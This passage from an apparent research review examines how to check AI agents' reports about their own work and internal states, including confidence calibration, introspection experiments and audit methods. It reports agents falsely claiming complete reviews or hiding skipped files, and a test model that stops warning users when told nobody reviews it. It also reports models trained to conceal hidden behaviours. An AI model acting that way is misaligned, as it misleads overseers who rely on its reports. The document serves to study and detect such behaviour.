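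The researchers also looked at questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but this applies to hard questions on which the extra reasoning doesn't help. Averaged over all five sets, calibration improved.

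In a further experiment, a model in a new session read the reasoning behind an answer and gave its own confidence in that answer. One prompt asked only for a judgement. A second asked the model to find flaws, and a third did the same but hid the original confidence. The neutral prompt slightly raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) on the three harder sets, while the two critical prompts lowered it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini improved, especially on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

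For example, on one chemistry question, o3-mini chose a wrong answer with 95% confidence. It kept the 95% under the neutral prompt, then gave 75% when it had to look for flaws and 80% when it couldn't see the earlier figure. Claude also chose a wrong answer, but its confidence rose from 90% to 95% under all three prompts.

A model's ECE can fall even if the model hasn't found its mistakes. On a set where most answers are wrong, any prompt that lowers every confidence by the same amount will improve calibration. To tell whether the model has found its mistakes, a checker has to measure whether confidence falls further on wrong answers than on right ones, as a study of coding agents did.

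### Agents' forecasts of their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the Kadavath team's question from single answers to whole jobs. They had an agent attempt 100 programming tasks, each of which required changes to about four files on average. A separate forecaster, built on the same model, could read the code but not run it. At different points, it estimated the agent's chance of success. The table gives the average estimates.

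| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, asked to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Claude's 17% late in the work is the only average in the table that is too low. The forecasters also struggled to tell successes from failures. Before the work, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, where 0.5 is chance. After they had seen the finished code, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, these differences could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that seeing the code made the forecasts worse. One task does show how a plausible result can mislead. A forecaster first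 gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact name that it couldn't look up. It raised this to 82% after reading the code, but the code failed.

The falling estimates during the work were of little use as a warning. Confidence dropped on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, and the drops were similar in size whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have stopped many successful runs.

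Asking the models to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods tested, but cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. However, it lowered GPT's confidence almost equally on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), and didn't improve its AUROC. Kaddour and colleagues note that a standard statistical correction of the ordinary estimates brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. That correction would mostly pull the estimates towards 35%, so they would give little information about any single task. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on failures than on successes, as it would if the prompt helped them find real faults, but neither result was statistically significant.

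In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working agent for a new estimate after every command on 499 programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models built for reasoning did no better than the others. In the other study, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The models and tasks differed, so the cause is uncertain, but it may be that the two studies asked different parties for the estimates. Barkan's agents judged their own work in the same conversation, a setting in which Khullar and colleagues found that models rate actions more favourably.

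Barkan and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from failure. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would break even on average. The model could see all earlier contracts and their results. After failing about half the time, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

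Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, nevertheless earned more as the series went on. They did so mainly by declining more contracts, and improved little at predicting which ones they could complete. The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates, so errors in those estimates caused most of the losses. Similarly, the agent in the off-switch game bypassed a useful checker because it believed its own inflated estimate.

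A model may not have much special knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or misuse a tool, and compared the predictions with the models' behaviour in nine evaluations. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" produced equally good predictions. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The only consistent effect of asking in the first person was to make the predictions more flattering.

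### Claims that the work is done

After the work, a checker can compare the agent's account with the log. Smyth and colleagues did this for twelve models in 1,140 file reviews, with their lenient test of whether an agent had touched a file. In 774 of the reviews (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. The final reports on those incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

- 409 (52.8%) claimed a complete review.
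- 213 (27.5%) didn't mention the gap.
- 152 (19.6%) admitted it.

The share that misled the reader, by a false claim or by omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 never misled by omission, while Grok 4.6 made few explicit false claims but often left the gap out. A checker that searched only for false statements would therefore have greatly underestimated how often Grok misled the reader.

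The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Coverage improved when the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents, but agents still hid the gap in 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model.

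These rates come from demanding conditions. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used small code repositories, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. Among fourteen combinations of model and software, most never took the shortcut and then claimed success in any of 12 attempts, and two products did so twice. Zero cases in 12 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 22%. Together, the two studies suggest that long, tedious jobs produce more false reports than short ones, and people are also least likely to check the long ones.

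Agents seem to tell the truth when they admit failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and then reported on the work. Nine reports made claims that the record didn't support, and all nine said the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program that differed from every version it had run. A statement that tests passed can thus be true only of an earlier version, so the checker needs to know which version the tests covered.

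Because of this asymmetry, a checker with limited time can accept most admissions without checking them and focus on claims of success. Yang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in real conversations. Among 339 false or unsupported claims that users had challenged, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. Sorting out a challenged report took 4.3 further messages from the user on average and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

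Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, that checks a report against the log behind it for the kinds of mismatch they had catalogued. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. GPT-6 Astra, the model the detector runs on, scored about 13 points lower when the researchers gave it the same material and only asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims. The detector scored higher because it told the model what to compare. Both the catalogue and the test reports came from one collection of conversations, so the detector may do less well on reports from other sources.

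### Training models to admit failure

A developer could try to fix false reports through training, but if the training rewards only correct answers, whether the model admits its failures is left to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times, changing only the random seed, on an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

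Tiny changes were enough to cause such differences. In one test, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer split up the calculations, which affects rounding but not the mathematics, and admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, they made ten copies of a half-trained model and continued training them on different random samples. The copies' admission rates ended between 11% and 88%. Larger models varied too, though their puzzle scores also varied more.

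The researchers then trained the model on a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% between runs. When a marker in the prompt did, 19 of 20 final models followed the rule perfectly. How often a model admits failure therefore probably varies between runs because ordinary training leaves it unspecified, not because of anything peculiar to honesty. A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed answers made admissions more consistent but lowered puzzle scores in the smallest models.

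For the shop, this means that a good record of admitting failures applies only to the trained version of the agent that produced it. The supplier could retrain the model, report the same score on every coding test and still deliver an agent that hides its failures.

The alternative is to reward the admission itself. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In December 2025, OpenAI published further work on training models to confess failures. Feng and colleagues group this work with methods that explicitly reward a reporting channel, unlike the training in their own experiments.

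The grader who assigns the reward needs to see the log as well as the model's final message. A grader who sees only the message can't distinguish an honest report of success from a false one, and may even mark down a report that admits a gap. Two rates then describe the result: the share of real failures the model confesses, and the share of its confessions that are true. The second rate is needed because a model could reach 100% on the first by confessing after every job, and its confessions would not show which jobs had failed.

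The three GPT-5.6 models in the file-review experiment, which came out after OpenAI changed its training for o3, misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what the rate would have been without that training, and a model that has learned to admit that a task is impossible may still not admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

### When two models agree

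If the agent's own report is unreliable, the engineer could ask a second model to judge the change. Shared errors would make their agreement less informative. To calculate by how much, suppose the agent and the second model each correctly judge changes as "safe" or "unsafe" in 80% of cases.

| Share of the agent's errors that the second model repeats | Both right | Both wrong | Agreements that are right |
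|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 60% | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

If the two models' errors are independent, agreement raises the engineer's confidence from 80% to 94%. If the second model repeats 60% of the agent's errors, agreement raises it only to 86%. In the last row, the second model adds nothing, although the two always agree. Frequent agreement could mean that both models are very accurate or that they share their errors, so she needs some cases with known answers to tell which row applies.

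Kaddour and colleagues provide such cases. Before the work began, their three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those agreements were correct. This means that three models from three companies agreed and were wrong on about 76 out of 100 tasks. The figure may reflect a strict way of counting, since each model forecast its own agent's success and the three agents didn't always have the same result. The main cause is still clear from the averages, since all three models expected success on almost every task and success was rare.

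When the researchers asked the three models to look for bugs in the finished work, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Wrong agreements fell to about 27 in 100 tasks. The models were still often wrong, but their disagreement now gave a checker a reason to look more closely.

Models can also make the same error. On the chemistry question in Mei's experiment, Claude and DeepSeek R1 chose the same wrong option out of four, with 90% and 95% confidence. Both argued that the product's name had to keep the word "hexahydro" from the starting material. One example can't show how often this happens, but a checker who saw two detailed and nearly identical arguments would probably have been convinced.

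In a smaller test by Kaddour and colleagues, with 25 tasks, having another company's model judge the code didn't remove overconfidence. GPT favoured its own code, giving it an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own code 72% and GPT's 91%. Both judges were overconfident about their own code and the other model's, and neither separated good code from bad much better than chance. Changing the judge therefore helped less than changing the instructions. In Yang's detector, too, the gain came from giving the same model better instructions.

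### Consistency checks

A checker without labels can still test whether a system's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the agent gives a 0.7 probability that the deletion is safe and, in a separate conversation, a 0.5 probability that it is unsafe. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2. If the true probability of "safe" is *p*, the errors are |0.7 − *p*| and |0.5 − (1 − *p*)|. These sum to at least 0.2 for any *p*, so at least one estimate is off by 0.1 or more.

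The checker can improve the numbers without knowing whether the deletion is safe. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4. The sum of the two squared errors then falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the deletion proves safe, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it proves unsafe.

Other rules of probability give further tests. The agent might estimate a 10% chance that some program reads the column, a 50% chance of harm if one does and a 1% chance of harm otherwise. These figures imply a total risk of

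0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

But a claim of 97% safety implies a risk of 0.03. At least one of the four figures must be wrong, and the engineer could ask the agent to justify each one.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts made at different times. Over a fixed group of tasks, the share that succeeds is a single number, so a calibrated agent's average forecast shouldn't change as the work proceeds. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters. A checker who didn't know the results could conclude that at least one of these averages was off by 20.5 points or more, half the gap between them. The actual success rate was 27%, so the first average was 31 points too high and the second was 10 points too low.

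Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. Estimates of 0.97 for "safe" and 0.03 for "unsafe" add up to 1 whether or not the checkout program reads the column. This is consistent with the theorem that label-free checks can't measure calibration in the worst case. A model that sees both questions together can also get the second estimate by subtracting the first from 1, so the checker should ask them in separate conversations.

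Another consistency check is to ask the same question many times. This can expose an answer that varies by chance, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such methods measure the model's internal state, not whether its answers are correct. If the model learned an error in training, every sample may repeat it. The paper reports no new measurements, but its argument fits well with the cases in which Kaddour's forecasters agreed on a wrong answer.

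### Work without a known answer

Almost all these experiments use tasks chosen because the results can be checked, for example with a test suite for code or an answer key for dates. Kaddour and colleagues point out that data analysis and experimental design often have no such ground truth, and that it is unclear what calibration would mean for writing or design. If two competent reviewers disagree about whether an analysis is sound, the label used to score the AI is itself an estimate.

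Good results on tasks that can be graded may not carry over to other tasks either. Mei's models were well calibrated on two question sets and badly calibrated on three others, all of which had answer keys. Smyth and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary work by having agents write open-ended reviews, but the record could show only whether an agent had opened the files and reported the planted defects, not whether the rest of the review was any good.

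Even complete logs don't always contain enough information to judge an agent's claim. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. For 56 of them, about one in seven, the records didn't show the state of the work clearly enough to determine what had been wrong with the claim. Other outcomes occur too late for an experiment to record. If an outside accounting service reads the shop's column once a year, every test on the day of the deletion could pass, and a researcher would mark the agent's claim that the deletion was safe as correct.

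## Experiments on reports of internal states and on access to internals

The shop's agent claimed that it had considered the state of the backups before rating its change "low". The logs can show whether it opened the backup files, but not whether their contents affected the rating. Researchers can test reports of this kind by planting a known state in a model, asking the model about it, and comparing the answer with what they planted.

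### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested nine Claude models in this way. The main experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept of dust inside the model.
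3. Tell the model that its activations may contain an injected "thought", and ask whether it detects one.
4. While it answers, add the vector to its activations at one layer (a stage of the network's computation). In control trials, add nothing.

The experiment directly tests two of Lindsey's criteria for introspection, that a report is accurate and that it depends on the state it describes, because the experimenter chooses the planted state and can remove it. To rule out a model that merely reads its own output, an answer counts only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept. The evidence for another criterion, that the model represents the state as its own, is indirect. The model is asked whether it detects anything, so an urge to say a planted word such as "dust" wouldn't by itself produce a "yes".

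Claude Opus 4.1 met the test's requirements in about 20% of trials, and no production model reported a thought in 100 control trials. The control result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A "yes" in this experiment is therefore much more informative than a "no". If half of all trials contained an injection and the model denied 80% of the injections, 44% of its denials would be wrong.

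The 20% figure applies to the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and the best injection strength. With weak injections, the model usually detected nothing. With very strong ones, it became incoherent or wrote about the concept without detecting the injection. In one failure, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

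Lindsey also checked for simpler explanations. The same vectors didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Random vectors had to be larger before the model reported a thought at all, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

However, performance depended on the explanation given in advance. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. An agent at work gets no warning that its activations may have changed, so the 20% detection rate measured with the explanation is probably too optimistic for ordinary use.

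Even a successful answer can contain invented details. The experiment can confirm that the model detected and named a concept, but it can't confirm the model's description of how the thought felt. Similarly, if the shop's agent correctly reported that it had considered the backups, its account of how it weighed them could still be made up.

In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it didn't belong, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model's account therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but an injected concept could make that account wrong.

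### How an internal change reaches the answer

Lindsey relied on another model to grade free-form answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids the need for a grading model by giving a model ten labelled words and injecting a concept at one of them or at none of them. The model must name the position or answer "none", and the researchers score only the first token of its answer. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

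| Model | Right position after an injection | Right "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages cover six ways of labelling the positions, and the results varied a lot with the labels. With digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier runs, so accuracy would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

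The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, small units that move information between positions in a text. In each model, 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads helped select the position. They then gave the gate heads values from an injection at one position and the router heads values from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

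Resetting the gate heads to their normal values made the models answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location. A model can thus report no change even when it contains information about one.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found the same separation on a larger scale. Ferrara asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether someone had altered their computation. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is practically chance. Yet a linear probe detected the alteration from the activations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. In a test with new alterations, a model trained for this kind of report correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

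Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so a checker who recorded only the answers could not have told altered runs from unaltered ones. The model's stated confidence in that answer distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.647.

The chance-level result doesn't necessarily conflict with the better results for locating injections. The mechanistic study selected concepts, layers and strengths that produced accurate reports, and gave the models a list of positions to choose from. Small models can apparently report some internal changes under favourable conditions but fail when asked a more general question. Ferrara didn't test the largest commercial models.

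### Introspection or anomaly detection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even successful detection may not be introspection. They set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the answer can't be inferred from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large could be accurate without meeting the second condition.

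To test whether models detect internal interventions in particular or just something unusual, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions asked them to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection. This suggests that the models detected only something unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey studied.

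Under the mechanistic study's broader view, detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. A checker doesn't need to settle the definition. If the shop's agent reports something wrong with its own processing, the engineer has a reason to investigate, but the cause could just as well be an odd request.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels calculated from their own activations. In one experiment, the labels showed whether a model relied more on a fact it had learned or on a contradictory claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B had predicted one set of labels with 46% accuracy. A simple classifier reached 50% using only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The model therefore didn't need to use its later activations to reach its accuracy.

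The same comparison would help assess the claim about the backups. If another model produced the same explanation from only the engineer's request and the agent's answer, the agent's explanation would be little evidence of what had happened inside the agent.

### Comparing stated and planted preferences

Injected concepts are unnatural and brief. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues used training to give a model more lasting preferences, which were never stated in words to the model. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau replicated and extended the method.

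They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character, for instance, might choose between washing machines, with a hidden weight *p*ᵢ on each of five attributes, such as price and noise. If *s*ᵢ is a machine's value on an attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, its score is

*U* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

Suppose for simplicity that there are only two attributes, price with weight −0.5 and capacity with weight 0.4. A machine with values 0.2 and 0.5 scores 0.10, while one with values 0.8 and 0.9 scores −0.04, so the character prefers the first. Training shows the model the right choices but not the weights. The researchers later infer the model's actual weights from new choices and ask it, in a separate conversation, to state them.

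Early in training, the inferred weights of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights but only 0.25 with the stated ones. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model's reports had become much more accurate, although nobody had trained it to report its preferences. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions correlated negatively with their choices.

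Correlation is a lenient measure of accuracy here. If the actual weights were 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, stated weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would correlate perfectly with them. But the third stated weight would have the wrong sign, so an attribute that counts against an option would be reported as counting in its favor. A checker who needs to know what the model will accept or reject should also compare the signs and sizes of the weights.

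Random weights make it hard for a model to guess its preferences from common sense, but they don't show that the model examines those preferences when it answers. It may instead recall a stored fact about itself. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett's team raised this possibility too. The difference would matter if the preferences changed later, because a stored description could go out of date while the model's choices followed the new preferences.

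Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked for a mechanism shared by choices and reports. They built 32 pairs of models. Each pair had one faithful and one unfaithful reporter, both trained on the same character. All 64 models made good choices. For each model, they estimated how much each part of its added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

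This is some evidence that the faithful reports drew on the preferences behind the choices rather than on a separate description. The measure doesn't require anyone to read the reports. However, all the faithful models started from one late version of the 32-billion-parameter model, and all the unfaithful ones from one early version, so some of the difference could come from the later version's extra training. A gap between two averages also doesn't give the error rate for an individual model, which the shop would need to judge its own agent.

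### What a numerical rating measures

Asking a model about its internal state can change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were. They compared these ratings with probes of the models' activations across 100 ten-turn conversations.

In the combinations of model and state where ratings and probe readings had a clear positive relationship, readings taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and readings taken just after it explained 13.6%. The question shifted the readings by about three standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the previous answer shifted them just as much. The ratings therefore reflected the state after the question better than the state before it, which the researchers wanted to know about.

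The ratings also did not reliably distinguish one state from another. A rating was more strongly related to the probe for its own state than to the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations, so a happiness rating could be a better measure of interest than of happiness.

A probe is an interpretation of the activations, so a weak relationship could come from an error in the probe. Martorell and Bianchi tested this by pushing the activations along each probe's direction. An outside model recognised the intended change in the text 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and state. The same push changed the ratings as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. They were still poor measurements, and they didn't improve with model size between 1 and 27 billion parameters.

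These results may not apply to stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found a confidence signal in Gemma 3 before it printed its rating, but they had already asked the model for one. A checker who wants to know an agent's state during a job would do better to record its activations at the time than to ask for a rating afterwards.

### Training models to report states that others can verify

Another approach is to train models on questions about their internals that have exact answers. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, did this mainly with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks called experts. One question is which expert the router ranked highest for the word "cat" at layer 17. The answer doesn't appear in the text, but anyone with full access to the model can look it up.

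Geiping requires that the state exist whether or not the model reports it, that the model's text not reveal it directly, and that natural changes in the state change the report. Training changes these states, so a label recorded in advance may soon be wrong, and Geiping took each label from the same computation used to train the model. Geiping also gave less weight to cases where the label could be guessed from a simple table of past answers.

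The main model, with 8 billion parameters, learned to name experts and alternative tokens fairly easily, but did not learn to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight. When two experts nearly tied, models named one of the two but could only guess which one the router had picked.

Some of these questions are relevant to the 97%. One asks for the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how spread out its token probabilities are:

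*H* = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

Here *q*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. The entropy would be 0 bits if "97" were certain and 1 bit if "97" and "95" were equally likely. An accurate report of the entropy would show the engineer that her agent could easily have given an answer other than "97". The supplier could check the report against the real probabilities, even if the engineer couldn't.

This wouldn't make "97" a correct estimate of safety. There is also little sign that training on verifiable states makes a model more honest about other states, since Geiping found honesty and truthfulness broadly unchanged. The training is useful for the states it includes, as long as someone with access keeps checking the answers.

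### What access to internals adds

If a model's own reports are unreliable, a checker could examine the model directly. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for this "white-box" access. They argue that it lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, study the mechanisms behind an answer, and use further training to bring out dormant abilities. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. To protect trade secrets, a developer could let auditors run any analysis on a model without letting them copy its weights.

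*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system and works with any kind of model. Broader access could expose company secrets or help attackers. Black-box access can be the minimum and still not be enough for a rigorous audit. The claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice is too strong, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

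Later experiments compared what checkers can find with different tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

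| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a second model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, with a second model writing prompts | 53.2% |
| Preset openings for answers, with a second model writing prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

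Black-box tools gave the best results, and most of the gain came from having a second model write many varied prompts. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents about their hidden behaviour and given the simpler training against confession. On models trained with example conversations, success stayed at about 34%.

These results don't show that the internals lacked useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed good clues on their own often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't separate clues from noise, or didn't turn clues into a correct guess. A stronger investigator might do better. The black-box tools required more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives, so a customer like the shop might not be able to use them.

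Internal evidence can also be missing during a test. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), white-box methods consistently did better than a baseline limited to inputs and outputs, but were less successful than other attacks. The researchers explain that a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using the secret internally, which leaves little to find in the activations.

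Further training gives a checker another way to look for hidden behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used the idea that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has it. A checker trains the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the adjustable weights change. The measure is

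*R* = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

One test model warned users about dangers unless its instructions said that nobody would review its responses. Ten prompting methods couldn't distinguish this model, or four others with different hidden behaviours, from harmless controls. When the checker could train 5% of the weights, all five models learned their hidden behaviour faster than the controls did. The checker had to guess the behaviour but didn't need to know what triggered it.

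The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, although the researchers saw no sign of this with their ordinary test prompts. With 5% of the weights open to training, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Developers probably train models against the last two, which might also have slowed the learning. In a separate test, Gemma 3 needed fewer adjustable weights to learn to express distress, a known tendency, than to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds. Developers are less likely to have trained it against those two behaviours.

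The right share of weights varied between behaviours and models, and the difference disappeared if the share was too small or too large. A checker therefore needs comparison models or behaviours to interpret the result. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. They suggest that developers could offer the method through a training service, so that outsiders could run the test without receiving the weights.

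More access makes more tests possible, as Casper's team argued, but the benefit depends on what the checker is looking for. Ferrara's probe had labelled examples of a specific alteration, while the AuditBench agent had to discover an unknown behaviour. Wang's white-box theorem shows that even full access doesn't replace outcome labels for measuring calibration. Outside evaluators can use only the access that their agreements with developers provide.

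### Whether approval should depend on internals

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that internal evidence is useful but reject it as the deciding condition for deployment. They set six requirements instead: approval covers a specific use, independent parties can check the system in that use, someone monitors it after release, a named organisation is accountable, people affected by its decisions can challenge them, and the responsible body can withdraw approval. Each requirement scores 1 if it is met and 0 if it isn't, and the lowest score decides, so a system with excellent test results but no monitoring would score 0.

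They compare this to surgery, where patients rely on examinations, supervised practice, liability and the power to revoke a licence rather than on a theory of how the surgeon's brain works. They also cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a task beyond the AI's abilities. Approval for one use therefore shouldn't extend automatically to another.

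The argument against requiring checkers to inspect a model's internals is strongest where they can verify results directly. The weakness of current white-box tools also supports it. Even the best tool in AuditBench failed to identify the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, so requiring inspection could give false reassurance.

Performance in a specific use can mislead too. Suppose the shop tested Kane's model with an engineer reviewing every response, saw that it always warned of dangers, and then removed the review because of this record. The model would now be told in its instructions that nobody was checking, and it would stop giving warnings. The shop could avoid this by also testing the model under unsupervised conditions, but only if it thought of that difference in advance. Monitoring might catch the problem only after harm had occurred.

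Monitoring is also often missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US regulator, which found that the documents for only 62 of them (9.0%) included a prospective study of performance after release. Under Konrad and colleagues' rule, a device without such monitoring would not be approved. Verified performance is a reasonable basis for permission, but regulators would have to enforce requirements, such as monitoring, that they now often leave out.

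Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is probably the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, but they argue that understanding a model doesn't mean being able to control it. They cite a medical experiment in which the model's internals revealed hazards better than its output reflected them, by 53 percentage points. This is a good argument against expecting a model to correct itself. But the gap also gives an outside checker that can hold answers a reason to read the internals, because the checker can act on the hazard signal without first repairing the model. The benefit of holding answers would also depend on how many harmless ones were held.

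## Monitors and people with power to intervene: records from use

Engineers gave checkers the power to intervene long before language models existed. The longest records come from aircraft and power stations, and companies that run coding agents have recently published some error rates. Whether intervention helps depends on how often the checker misses a danger or steps in needlessly, and on how much harm those mistakes do.

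### A simple monitor with a safe fallback

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify fully with a simpler one that engineers have verified. The verified controller takes over when something threatens the safety conditions, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats Simplex as one of a family of designs in which a monitor passes the main controller's commands through unchanged unless they would make the system unsafe. The main controller may also be a person.

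The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can no longer save it. If a car is *d* metres from the wall and its brakes can take off *b* metres per second every second, it can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies

*v*² ≤ 2*bd*

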